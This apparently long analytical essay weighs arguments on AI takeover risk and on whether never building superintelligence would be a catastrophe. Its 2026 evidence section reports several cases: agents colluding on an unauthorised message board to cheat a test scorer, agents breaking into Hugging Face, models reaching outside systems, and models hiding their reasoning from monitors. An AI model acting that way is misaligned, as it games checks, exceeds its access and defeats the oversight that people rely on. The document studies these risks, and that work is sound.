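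An AI with an incentive to gain power might not act on it. An AI whose only goal is to finish this afternoon's task has little use for power next year, and one that gives high priority to obeying rules might turn down power it could use. The premise is most convincing for agents with ambitious aims for the distant future. It is less clear whether companies will build many agents of that kind than whether they will build agents at all.

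Barnett objects that even rogue AIs might not be very dangerous. Citing the economist Robin Hanson, he suggests that they would mainly want freedom, perhaps including the right to own property and choose their work. He finds it unclear why they would kill everyone to get it. People deceive each other all the time, he adds, and this hasn't led to the extermination of everyone without power. He would rather build institutions that help humans and AIs settle conflicts peacefully.

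Such institutions work among people partly because even the powerful need other people's labour, and because no individual can overpower all the rest. A group of AIs that could run mines, factories and power stations without human workers would have much less to gain from keeping the peace with us. History is also less reassuring than Barnett suggests. Nielsen notes that colonial powers destroyed or oppressed indigenous peoples who were in their way, often out of indifference. Hanson's argument works better against the narrower claim that AIs in power would certainly kill everyone. Some AIs might leave humans alone because doing so would take fewer resources, or simply because they preferred to.

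### Stopping it in time

People might find it hard to turn the AIs off. Nielsen compares this to turning off Facebook, which would be hard even if we decided it was bad for society, because so many people and businesses depend on it and powerful interests would defend it. He also thinks people would probably be willing to hand machines a lot of power. The Soviet Union, for example, built a system called Dead Hand to launch its nuclear weapons automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

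How much power AIs would have to seize depends on how much people had already given them. Carlsmith describes a spectrum from an AI that a laboratory keeps in a secure environment and never uses, but which escapes and takes over anyway, to AIs that already run the companies, courts and armies with everyone's consent when they start to go rogue. The first case requires an AI with astonishing abilities, while the AIs in the second could be much less capable because people had spent years handing them power through decisions that each seemed reasonable at the time.

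Those years would also give people time to respond. Barnett expected governments to regulate AI, monitor its training and hold people liable for harm, and he expected public attention to grow roughly in proportion to how impressive the systems became. The politics of 2026 fit that forecast well. Carlsmith adds that almost everyone has a reason to avoid losing control, including developers who begin recklessly, so better information about the danger could make them more careful.

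Nielsen accepts that societies have usually dealt with the problems of new technologies as they came up, and he expects this to work well with AI in the short term. He worries about what will happen if AI then improves faster than institutions can adapt. Early success might make things worse, since people who had seen many small problems fixed would probably trust AI with more. Experts can also badly misjudge sudden change. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

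This premise depends heavily on how fast AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If that takes decades, people will probably see many failures while they can still fix them, but if it takes months, they may see very few.

### One ruler or many

Many stories about AI takeover involve one machine that rules the world. Bostrom calls a single agency with that kind of power a "singleton". Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that no singleton could last. A mind large enough to run the world would need specialised parts, and those parts would develop their own interests, as armies and intelligence agencies do. With no outside enemy to unite them, they would compete and sometimes fight. The singleton's values would also be unstable, because it would change the world until its original concepts no longer fitted. MIRI spent years trying and failing to find a mathematical design for an agent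 that would provably keep its goals and remain united.

The comparison with human institutions deserves some weight, since none has kept its values and unity for very long. The mathematical part of the argument is weaker. Results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself, but they don't show that an AI will lose its goals in practice. A bank's computers can follow the same rules for decades without any proof that they always will. A digital mind could also restore itself from a backup, which no empire has been able to do.

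The bigger problem with the objection is that humans could lose control without a singleton. Rogue AIs could compete with one another and still hold all the power between them, so Carlsmith dislikes the term "AI takeover", which suggests a single coordinated effort. Similarly, humans have kept power over chimpanzees despite fighting wars with one another and never forming a united empire.

Palladium predicts that the future will be highly advanced and possibly "incompatible with natural humanity". It rejects the idea that one set of values will rule the universe forever, but it does not promise that people will keep their place in that future. If it is right, the last premise of the argument needs rewording, because humanity could lose power permanently even if no particular AI regime lasted forever.

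A world of many AIs could also be safer because some of them might be benign, and these could detect rogue AIs and help people resist them. This defence works best if the AIs differ from one another, but companies tend to run huge numbers of copies of a few models. Copies share their flaws, so a million of them may behave more like one AI than like a million independent ones.

Having many AIs also means that many people can use them. Nielsen believes the fundamental danger is the power of superintelligence, whether humans or runaway machines use it. One developer's well-behaved AI does little good if someone else removes another AI's safeguards and uses it to build weapons. An AI that obeys a murderous owner isn't misaligned, so misuse is a separate route to disaster from misalignment. But the two can easily combine, since people in conflict would have less time to watch for AIs that nobody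 controls.

### How likely is the whole chain?

If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33%. At 90% each it is about 59%, and at 50% each it is about 3%. Moderate disagreements about each premise can therefore lead to a large disagreement about the conclusion.

This kind of calculation can mislead. Dividing the story into more steps tends to lower the answer, because people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, even when it almost follows from the previous one. The argument also applies again each time someone builds a more powerful AI. If humanity had a 2% chance of losing control with each new generation, it would have only about a 36% chance of keeping control through 50 generations. The risk per generation might fall, though, if safe AIs help make their successors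 safe.

Experts' estimates of the risk don't settle much. *The Problem* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, as saying that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. It also quotes him as saying in 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Nielsen compares the debate to one in early twentieth-century climate science, when Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Better models and decades of observation eventually settled that question, but he says we still have only simple models for superintelligence.

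### Evidence from 2026

Researchers have begun to make such observations. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, each in a separate environment. About 1,200 of them began communicating on an unauthorised message board and used it to help one another cheat. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated together. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, summarises the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

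The agents' aims were quite mundane. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Many tried to make their cheating look legitimate, partly because they wrongly believed the scorer would fail them for cheating. Even so, the investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

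This is a clear, small-scale example of instrumental convergence. Agents trying to pass a test sought access and information they hadn't been given, and broke into another company to get them. MIRI's leaders see the events as part of a larger pattern. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), which looks back on the year since their book came out, describes swarms of agents that chose leaders, gathered resources and made sacrifices for the group. But Greenblatt reports no desire to rule the world, which is very different from a desire to beat a scoring system.

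The incident also bears on whether one AI or many would rule. No single AI commanded the 700, though one agent with a larger budget organised much of the research into cheating. Most of the agents in the attack were running the same unreleased model, and these copies, which had been working separately, found each other and began to cooperate. A second model accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

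People stopped the attack, but not quickly. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigation covered only the week up to that date and did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its own Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. An AI that believes its target is simulated may have no bad intentions, so these cases show little about the models' goals. They show more about oversight, because Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts,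 missed one of the four cases, which had happened in January and came to light in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that current models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both widespread and unknown to the company. It claims only that catastrophe is "somewhat likely" to be prevented if such misalignment does exist. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

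Three METR staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying only on the company's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

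Safety that comes from a lack of ability will disappear as models improve, so something else will have to replace it. One candidate is better monitoring, where people or other AIs watch what an agent does and read its written reasoning. In tests of unreleased models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that monitoring is getting harder. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the institute expected.

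The other candidate is better evidence about AIs' motives. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to seize control, and when a model scores well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra also reports, more hopefully, that after the summer's incidents both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed down some of their training to improve safety. So far, people have noticed misbehaviour and responded to it after delays of weeks or months. Those delays are tolerable with today's models but might not be with a superintelligence.

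### A universe without conscious life

When most people consider how bad a permanent takeover by misaligned AIs would be, they imagine that the AIs kill everyone and have no conscious experience.

For people alive at the time, this would be as bad as any other way of dying young, and it would happen to all of them. On the impersonal view, it is also the loss of everything later generations could have had. If only conscious beings can be better or worse off, a future without any has zero value, the same as if an asteroid had sterilised the Earth. The AI outcome might be slightly worse than the asteroid, because AIs that spread through space could use up resources or displace other life that might otherwise have produced something good.

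### Humans alive but powerless

Hanson's argument makes it plausible that some AIs would let people live. A civilisation with the resources of many stars could leave the Earth alone and give up only a tiny share of those resources, so even a weak preference for keeping humans around might be enough. By the same reasoning, humanity might be doomed if the AIs even slightly preferred to use the Earth's materials.

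People might live very well under such an arrangement. If the AIs shared their medicine, people could have longer, healthier lives than anyone can today, and someone who cares mainly about the people now alive might prefer that to a future in which humans stay in charge and die at 80. But, as in the wildlife refuge that Cappelen and colleagues imagine, people would depend on keepers whose goals might change. If Palladium is right that such rulers can't keep their values stable, a guarantee from one generation of AIs would give people little protection under the next.

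On the impersonal view, the humans' comfort matters little compared with what the AIs do with everything else, so how good the outcome is depends largely on whether those AIs have lives that can go well.

### AIs whose lives have value

Many people who worry about misalignment expect AIs with the wrong goals to leave the universe without anything of value, but some utilitarians disagree. Total utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up the wellbeing of everyone in it, human or not. If unaligned AIs are conscious and their lives go well, a future run by them could be worth as much as one run by people, or more. Making AIs share human preferences would then matter much less for the long run than it seems to, although it would still matter a great deal to humans.

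This argument depends first on whether very capable minds are usually conscious. Consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Octopuses are probably conscious, and our last common ancestor with them was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it may be a natural result of building a sophisticated mind. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when it becomes available to many parts of the mind at once.

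Those who expect an AI-run future to be a wasteland often see intelligence differently, as the ability to find actions that achieve a goal. They see joy, curiosity and friendship as things that humans happen to want, and that a machine could lack without being any less capable. On this view, octopuses are weak evidence about machines, because evolution might have used feelings to steer animals while engineers found another way. Nobody yet knows which view of intelligence is right, so a confident estimate of the value of an AI-run future is partly a guess about this question.

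The two sides can also agree that the AIs are conscious and still disagree about what makes a life go well. Suppose the AIs take real pleasure in making paperclips. A person who longs for an expensive watch wants something just as arbitrary, and most of us think it is good for that person to be happy. If happiness is what counts, the AIs' happiness counts too. Someone else might hold that a good future also needs love, beauty, understanding and variety, and that a trillion contented paperclip makers would be a poor substitute. According to Palladium, Yudkowsky holds something close to this view and regards human goodness as a lucky accident of evolution that nothing would replace if we lost it.

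| | Only happiness counts | Satisfied preferences count | A good future needs things like love and beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The AIs are conscious** | Could be as good as a human future, or terrible | Could be as good as a human future | Worth little, unless the AIs care about those things too |
| **The AIs are not conscious** | Worth nothing | Could still be good, if preferences without feelings count | Worth little or nothing |

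The right-hand column depends on how strange the AIs' goals would be. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so even a misaligned model will probably have picked up human ideas about what is worth wanting. Its values might resemble ours more than those of the AI in the traditional picture, which has more or less random goals, such as making paperclips. That resemblance might not be enough, since a small difference in values could grow into a large one when the AI has the power to reshape everything.

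How much would be lost also depends on how good a future under human control would be. Very few people are total utilitarians, and most people who are not having children show little interest in creating more happy beings for those beings' own sake. Humans create tens of billions of farm animals a year for food, and many of them live badly. If humans kept control of AI, they might spend most of their wealth on their own comfort, and the machines doing the work would be conscious only if conscious machines happened to be cheaper or better at it, just as in a future run by AIs.

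A related argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* is that if millennia of cultural and biological change wouldn't make our civilisation less valuable, it is odd to worry so much about giving AIs exactly the right values. And if human values are fragile, things other than AI could ruin them too. Comparing an AI-run future with the best possible human one sets the standard too high.

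A good reply to all this is that keeping humans in charge preserves options. If humans stay in control and later learn that certain AIs would have wonderful lives, they can still create those AIs. But if AIs take over first and turn out not to be conscious, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Critics answer that an option is valuable only if people would use it well, which our treatment of farm animals gives us some reason to doubt. They add that waiting also does harm, since people die of old age in the meantime. Both points make the option less valuable, but it still seems worth a lot while we are this uncertain about machine consciousness.

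Palladium suggests that the natural process that produced humans and their values may itself be good, so whatever survives the struggle among future AIs will inherit what was worth keeping. But the same process also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps. Winning a struggle shows that something was good at surviving, but we would need another reason to think it was good in any other way.

Whether an AI takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends on these disputes. Suppose we could otherwise expect a future worth 100, and the AIs would create one worth 40. The takeover would then destroy 60% of the expected value, so it would be an existential catastrophe if Greaves's threshold is 50% but not if it is 90%. If the AIs' future were worth 95, the takeover would not be an existential catastrophe at either threshold, even if every human died at the start of it.

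If AIs can have good lives, they can also be wronged. Carlsmith thinks AIs may well have interests that matter morally, and says that if they do, nearly all the techniques for controlling them raise disturbing ethical questions. A takeover by AIs that people had mistreated would still be a disaster for humans, but it would be harder to describe as a contest between a good side and a bad one.

### Worse than extinction

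Extinction would end misery as well as happiness, so a future with enough suffering would be worse than extinction. Researchers call the danger of suffering on an astronomical scale a suffering risk, or s-risk. An AI could cause it without wanting anybody to suffer, just as people who want cheap meat don't want animals to be miserable. If an economy run by AIs needed huge numbers of working minds, and fear or stress made those minds more productive, competition would favour creating frightened or stressed minds. There is some reason to hope this wouldn't happen, because pain is a crude way to motivate a mind that can foresee the results of its actions, and even people with very demanding goals mostly try to avoid pain.

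Conflict between AIs could also lead to suffering on this scale. If several AIs shared power, one might threaten to torment minds that another cared about, and might sometimes carry out the threat. In this respect, many AIs could be more dangerous than a single indifferent ruler, which would have no rivals to threaten.

An AI with nearly the right goals could be worse than one with completely alien goals. An AI whose only goal was making paperclips would have no reason to keep people alive once it had taken their resources. An AI that highly valued human survival but not human happiness might keep people alive in terrible conditions for a very long time.

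These outcomes may be unlikely, but they can greatly affect how bad we should consider a takeover. Suppose a flourishing human future is worth 100 and an empty universe 0. Suppose also that a takeover has a 69% chance of leading to an empty universe, a 30% chance of leading to an AI civilisation worth 40, and a 1% chance of leading to vast suffering worth −100. Its expected value is 12 − 1 = 11. If the chance of vast suffering rises to 10% and the chance of an empty universe falls to 60%, the expected value drops to 2. If the suffering is also five times as bad, at −500, the expected value drops to −38, and immediate extinction would be better than the takeover.

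Nobody has good evidence for any of these probabilities. The values are just as uncertain, because people disagree about how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness could make up for the worst kinds of suffering should fear the 1% outcome more than the 69% outcome.

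## The argument that never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe

Many of the people who most fear a takeover by superintelligence think that never building it would also be a catastrophe, even though that would avoid a takeover. They argue, roughly, that the best futures open to humanity need abilities far beyond our own, which only superintelligence can supply. Meanwhile, other dangers pile up that a superintelligence could have kept under control. They conclude that if humanity gives up superintelligence forever, it loses most of what the future could hold.

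The argument has two parts. A civilisation without superintelligence might fall far short of what was possible, even if it were perfectly safe, and it might sooner or later meet a disaster it couldn't handle. Either part could support the conclusion on its own, so a critic has to answer both.

### Who holds this view

Bostrom made both arguments in a 2023 interview with the online magazine UnHerd. He said that "all the paths to really great futures" eventually lead through superintelligence, and that he would like AI to arrive before any radical advance in biotechnology. By 2025 he was saying explicitly that never developing superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe. His 2013 definitions already supported this view, since they count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

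In June 2022, Bensinger reported that MIRI's leaders thought never building AGI "would be the worst catastrophe in history", would lose nearly all of the future's value, and was not an acceptable option. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* reproduces his post.

MIRI now campaigns for a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, but its public statements suggest that it still thinks never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe. In the first footnote of the communications strategy that sets out the campaign, MIRI (2024) writes that never building AI smarter than people "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential". Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the point in the online supplement to their 2025 book. *The Problem* advises against building superintelligence "at all, at minimum until" certain conditions hold, which leaves room to build it later. "Tragic" is milder than "the worst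 catastrophe in history", but this may only be a change of emphasis, since MIRI begins the footnote by saying that it remains committed to the idea.

*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* helps reconcile the two positions. Soares and Yudkowsky believe that people at their current level of intelligence shouldn't try to align a superintelligence. They would first enhance human thinking, for example by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

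Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses the two of hiding this hope from readers of their book, where they write that humanity could still decide not to build superintelligence. The complaint has some merit, because a reader could easily take that to mean never building it. But they state the hope plainly in the supplement, and the article's claim that they want superintelligence as soon as possible is hard to reconcile with their call for a halt with no time limit.

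None of these people is a neutral judge of how good a superhuman future would be. Yudkowsky spent several years hoping to create AI as quickly as possible before he decided that AI wouldn't be aligned by default. Soares calls himself a transhumanist, meaning someone who wants to use technology to go beyond human limits. Their enthusiasm shows that a person can fear superintelligence without disliking technology, but it doesn't establish how much humanity would lose without superintelligence.

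### Soares's odds

In 2022, Soares put rough numbers on that loss. He sorted possible futures into seven classes, which Bensinger had helped to define, according to how much good comes of the part of the universe that humanity could ever reach. He then considered four scenarios:

- Humans build superintelligence and solve every problem involved in aiming it at what they would ideally want.
- Humans carry on without ever building it.
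- Aliens who have safely built their own superintelligence take over.
- Humans build a misaligned superintelligence.

His vague intuition was that the value of the future falls by a large factor with each step down this list.

The first scenario assumes complete success, so it can be used to estimate the value of success but not its likelihood. The second is more restrictive than it sounds, because it rules out radical enhancement of human intelligence as well as advanced AI. Soares finds this so implausible that, to explain it, he imagines we are living in a simulation whose operator keeps stopping us from using either technology. A world that gave up superintelligent AI but enhanced human intelligence, which he and Yudkowsky would like to do first, should do better than his numbers suggest.

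For humans without superintelligence, his odds from the best class to the worst are 1:5:7:5:14:1, with the seventh class near zero. This gives the fifth class a probability of 14/33, or about 42%. His odds are 10:50:2:5:5:1 if no aliens or alien-built AIs ever interfere.

| Class | What it means | Humans without superintelligence | The same, with no alien interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong Utopia** | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 3% | 14% |
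| **Weak Utopia** | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations | 15% | 68% |
| **Pretty Good** | Less again, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 21% | 3% |
| **Conscious Meh** | Less again, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 15% | 7% |
| **Unconscious Meh** | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 42% | 7% |
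| **Weak Dystopia** | Worse than an empty universe | 3% | 1% |
| **Strong Dystopia** | About as bad as physically possible | near 0% | near 0% |

Soares described all these numbers as off the cuff and expected to find some inconsistent if he thought longer. They are still useful for seeing which of his beliefs lead to his conclusion.

### How much depends on aliens

The chance of a utopia, strong or weak, is 18% in the first column of numbers and 82% in the second. Soares got the lower figure by assuming that humans without superintelligence would have a 20% chance of keeping control of their part of the universe. He gave a 50% chance that aliens would eventually overpower them and a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would.

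If humans keep control 20% of the time and reach a utopia in 82% of those cases, that accounts for about 16 of the 18 percentage points. The bottom four classes have a combined probability of 61%, and cases with humans in control contribute only about 3 of those points. The other 58 come from aliens and their AIs, so they account for about 95% of Soares's pessimism about a future in which humans never build superintelligence.

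Soares expects visitors because humanity seems to have appeared early in the history of the universe. If intelligent life is common, expansionist civilisations will soon occupy most of the available space, and any new species has to evolve before then. If it is very rare, we had no particular reason to appear early. He therefore considers our early arrival weak to moderate evidence that other civilisations exist.

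*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* gives a reason to be less confident. People often estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors, such as how many stars have planets and how often life begins. With a single best guess for each factor, the answer can easily be large. The paper instead repeatedly draws each factor at random from the whole range that scientists consider possible. In many of those draws, at least one factor is tiny and the galaxy is empty except for us. This is consistent with Soares's view, since he places the nearest aliens more than 100 million light-years away. But the same uncertainty about how often life begins applies to other galaxies, and his 80% makes little allowance for it.

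The distances also matter for what we should call a catastrophe. Soares expects any encounter to be hundreds of millions or billions of years away. Suppose a human civilisation without superintelligence flourished for 500 million years and then lost a war with aliens. It would have lasted more than a thousand times as long as our species has so far. Someone who adds up all the value the universe could hold might still regard this as an enormous loss, because many stars will burn for far longer. But it would be strange to call it the worst catastrophe in history, and it would be no misfortune for anyone alive in the next several hundred million years, provided nothing else had gone wrong first.

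Being conquered by aliens would also be a smaller loss if they used the stars well. Soares guesses that most alien civilisations would be better than an empty universe but much worse than a human civilisation. This guess is extremely uncertain because nobody has ever observed an alien civilisation.

### Whether the loss is "orders of magnitude"

Soares's default guess is that giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse than if people used a fully aligned superintelligence, which implies a factor of at least a hundred. His own odds don't support a gap that large for the average outcome.

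Suppose the best possible future is worth 100. Without alien interference, he gives a 14% chance of a Strong Utopia, which is worth at least 95. That class alone adds about 13 to the expected value, so the future without superintelligence is worse by a factor of at most about 8. With aliens included, the chance falls to 3% and the contribution to about 2.9, so the factor is at most about 35. The other classes that are better than nothing would reduce both factors. Only the dystopias could increase them. With aliens included, a Weak Dystopia would have to average about −60 or worse to bring the expected value down to 1.

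Soares could reply that he meant the typical outcome. Without aliens, the most likely class by far is Weak Utopia, which has an upper limit of 95 but no numerical lower limit. If glorious human civilisations throughout the reachable universe are worth less than 1, compared with 100 for what superhuman minds could enjoy, he is right that the typical future without superintelligence is orders of magnitude worse. If they are worth 50, the typical loss is about half.

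Whether never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe depends on how much better existence could get for minds beyond ours. Soares thinks that holding human intelligence at its present level would rule out most possible kinds of mind and a huge fraction of the potential value. But he isn't sure that a mind the size of a solar system would use its energy better than a civilisation of smaller minds enjoying each other's company. If it wouldn't, much of the gap between the top two classes of outcome would have to come from superintelligence organising the future more wisely, and people might slowly learn to do that themselves.

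### What slow progress could reach

A civilisation with hundreds of millions of years ahead of it does not need to hurry. *The future of growth* considers what would happen if humanity kept increasing its energy use by 2.3% a year, or roughly tenfold each century. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶, so energy use at that rate would match the Sun's whole output in a little over 1,300 years. If people somehow went on to use all the stars in the Milky Way, turning the galaxy's remaining ordinary matter into new stars would then give them only about 50 more years of growth.

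Nobody could keep to that schedule, if only because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. But a civilisation that grew a hundred times more slowly, at 0.023% a year, would still reach the Sun's output in about 130,000 years, which is a short time compared with 500 million years. *What might we infer about optimized futures?* argues that technology probably has limits, though perhaps well beyond the ones we now envisage. If so, an early lead in technology matters less once everyone has had time to get close to those limits.

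This also weakens the argument about aliens. Soares doesn't expect serious wars between civilisations at the highest level of technology, because he thinks neither could easily destroy the other. He assumes that humans without superintelligence would never reach that level. But with a few hundred million years to prepare, they might get close enough to be hard to conquer.

However, energy and machinery don't guarantee a good future. People can hold fewer than ten items in working memory, while a superintelligence might attend to millions of complicated thoughts at once. More time doesn't always make up for that difference. A toddler who studied a chessboard for a century without growing up wouldn't become a grandmaster. In Soares's view, a more intelligent mind sometimes only finds an answer sooner, but it can also find answers that a lesser mind never would.

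But humanity has advantages the toddler lacks. People write things down, divide the work and use computers to remember and calculate, and together they have solved problems no individual could hold in mind. Soares accepts that a very large number of ordinary people, working together in just the right way and willing to go very slowly, could probably do a decent amount of what a superintelligence would do. His 14% chance of a Strong Utopia implies that they might do nearly all of it.

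### Superintelligence as protection

The argument about survival doesn't depend on claims about superhuman joys. Bostrom explained it to UnHerd by imagining three dangerous technologies: advanced synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and superintelligence. Humanity has to survive all three if superintelligence comes last, but a superintelligence that comes first and goes well can deal with the other two.

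Suppose superintelligence and two other technologies each have a 10% chance of killing everyone. If superintelligence comes last, humanity's chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If it comes first and eliminates the other two risks, the chance is 90%. Building it first is still safer even if an early arrival makes it more dangerous, as long as its risk stays below about 27%. Bostrom adds that the real choice is more complicated, because people need time to prepare for AI.

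This argument is about the order of arrival, and it works less well against never building superintelligence. A humanity that never builds it faces only the other two dangers and has a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance of surviving, which is worse than the 90% chance from building it first. But if superintelligence has a 25% chance of killing everyone, building it first gives a 75% chance of survival, and never building it is safer. On these assumptions, superintelligence improves humanity's chances only if it is less dangerous than all the dangers it would protect us from combined.

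Those assumptions treat biotechnology and nanotechnology as dangers that humanity has to survive only once. But a technology that lets a small group kill billions of people would still exist the following year, and so would people who might want to use it. If humanity never built superintelligence, any constant yearly risk of extinction would eventually end it. At a risk of 0.01% a year, humanity would last 10,000 years on average, far short of hundreds of millions.

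But the yearly risk might fall. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and halves every century. The risks then add up to a finite total, and humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving them all. Anyone making the argument therefore needs a reason to think that people without superintelligence couldn't keep making their world safer. Defences such as vaccines and air filters can improve along with weapons, but an attacker needs to succeed only once.

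Soares is pessimistic about aliens but fairly optimistic about humans left to themselves. He thinks that hardly any natural disaster could kill everyone once people had spread a little way through space, and that humans would probably do fine as long as they remained free to leave a failing society and start another. Without that freedom, he sees a large chance that humanity would get stuck in some terrible arrangement. Settling space also protects less against a weapon or an ideology that can travel between settlements than against an asteroid.

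Bostrom and Soares reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Bostrom worries that humanity would destroy itself by some other means, perhaps long before it met aliens, while Soares expects the main threat to come from outside humanity. Rejecting Soares's claims about aliens therefore doesn't answer Bostrom's argument.

Superintelligence might not provide the protection even if it were built. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) examines the suggestion that people should accept worse climate change in the short term to build a superintelligence that will then solve it. The paper finds too little reason to believe that humanity is close to a superintelligence capable of resolving its major problems. How close it is matters less to an argument about never building one. But climate change also raises a doubt that better AI wouldn't remove, because people already know many ways to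 cut emissions and disagree about who should pay for them. A superintelligence could invent cheaper ways and might help governments reach a deal. If governments still refused, it could protect people only by overruling those governments, which many people would count among the dangers of superintelligence.

### How much better than a good future?

Anyone who says that humanity would lose most of its potential is comparing the future it would have with the best it could have had. *No Easy Eutopia* defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "eutopia" as a future with at least 90% of that value. If superintelligence makes some extraordinarily good futures possible, it raises the standard for all the others, so an ordinary good future looks like a failure even though nobody in it is any worse off.

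A thought experiment in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* tests whether we value futures this way. It describes a "common-sense utopia", in which people are free and wonderfully happy, science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and animals suffer very little. We can either have this for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of a truly best future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. Most people's intuition strongly favours the certain utopia.

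If that intuition is right and extinction is worth nothing, the common-sense utopia must be worth more than 10% of the best future, so settling for it would lose less than 90% of the value. That loss would not be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's stricter threshold, but it might be on her 50% threshold. The intuition could be misleading, since people often prefer a certain gain to a gamble with a higher average value. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that a very good human future is worth almost nothing compared with a superhuman one.

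How bad it would be never to build superintelligence depends largely on whether value has a ceiling, a question *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) discusses at length. On an unbounded view, twice as many equally good lives can be twice as good, without limit. A civilisation that stayed on Earth would waste nearly all the value it could have created, because it would use only one of the hundred billion or more stars in our galaxy. On a bounded view, each addition matters less as the total approaches a maximum. For example, suppose the first trillion good lives take the world halfway to the ceiling, and every further trillion covers half of the remaining distance. Five trillion lives would then reach 97% of the ceiling. A population of ten billion, with each person living for 100 years, would reach that total in 50,000 years without leaving Earth.

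Bounded views don't necessarily make a eutopia easy to reach. MacAskill also considers that a future's value might be the product of several factors, so that a serious failure in one would destroy most of the value. A society might be rich, free and peaceful and still treat animals or digital minds terribly. A future that scored 50% on each of five such factors would achieve only about 3% of the possible value.

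People may be making moral mistakes they can't see, which could be a reason to want superintelligent advice. But a civilisation with superintelligence could make the same mistakes on a much larger scale if those in charge never asked for the advice or ignored it. To estimate how much humanity would lose without superintelligence, we should compare the likely future without it to the likely future with it. Using the best feasible future for the comparison would overstate the loss if few societies would ever achieve it.

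### The claims of people who will never exist

Even if the loss would be enormous, it consists largely of good lives that are never lived, and no one would be around to miss them. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, an article sympathetic to transhumanism, reserves the word "catastrophe" for events that kill large numbers of people alive today. It rejects neglecting present people's needs to make it more likely that larger numbers will be born later. By that standard, an AI that killed everyone would be a catastrophe, but a peaceful future without superintelligence would not.

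People alive today could still lose a lot, since superintelligence might have cured their diseases and slowed their ageing. That is a reason to want it soon, but it doesn't explain why we should care if it doesn't exist in the year 10,000.

A defender of the argument might point out that some of the losers will exist. People will be living in the year 10,000 whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, and without it their lives might be much worse than lives could have been. This defense faces what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Superintelligence would affect who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations almost entirely different people would be born. A woman born in the year 10,000 in a world without superintelligence couldn't complain that she would have been better off with it, because she would never have existed in a world that had it.

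Most people don't think this settles the matter. If we used up the world's resources and left our descendants poor but glad to be alive, we would have done something wrong, even if saving those resources would have meant that different, richer people existed instead. That is because, if people will exist either way, it is better if they are people whose lives go better. Someone can accept this modest principle without believing that we have any reason to create extra people.

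The modest principle gives the argument some force but makes the loss smaller, because we can no longer multiply by the number of stars that humanity might have filled with happy people. The loss now consists of the difference between how well people would live with superintelligence and without it, plus the chance that without it there would be no people at all.

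## The argument that humanity should never build superintelligence

Someone can accept that a future without superintelligence would fall far short of the best possible one and still think nobody should ever build it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds this position. "A pause is not enough," he said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). "It has to be a permanent ban."

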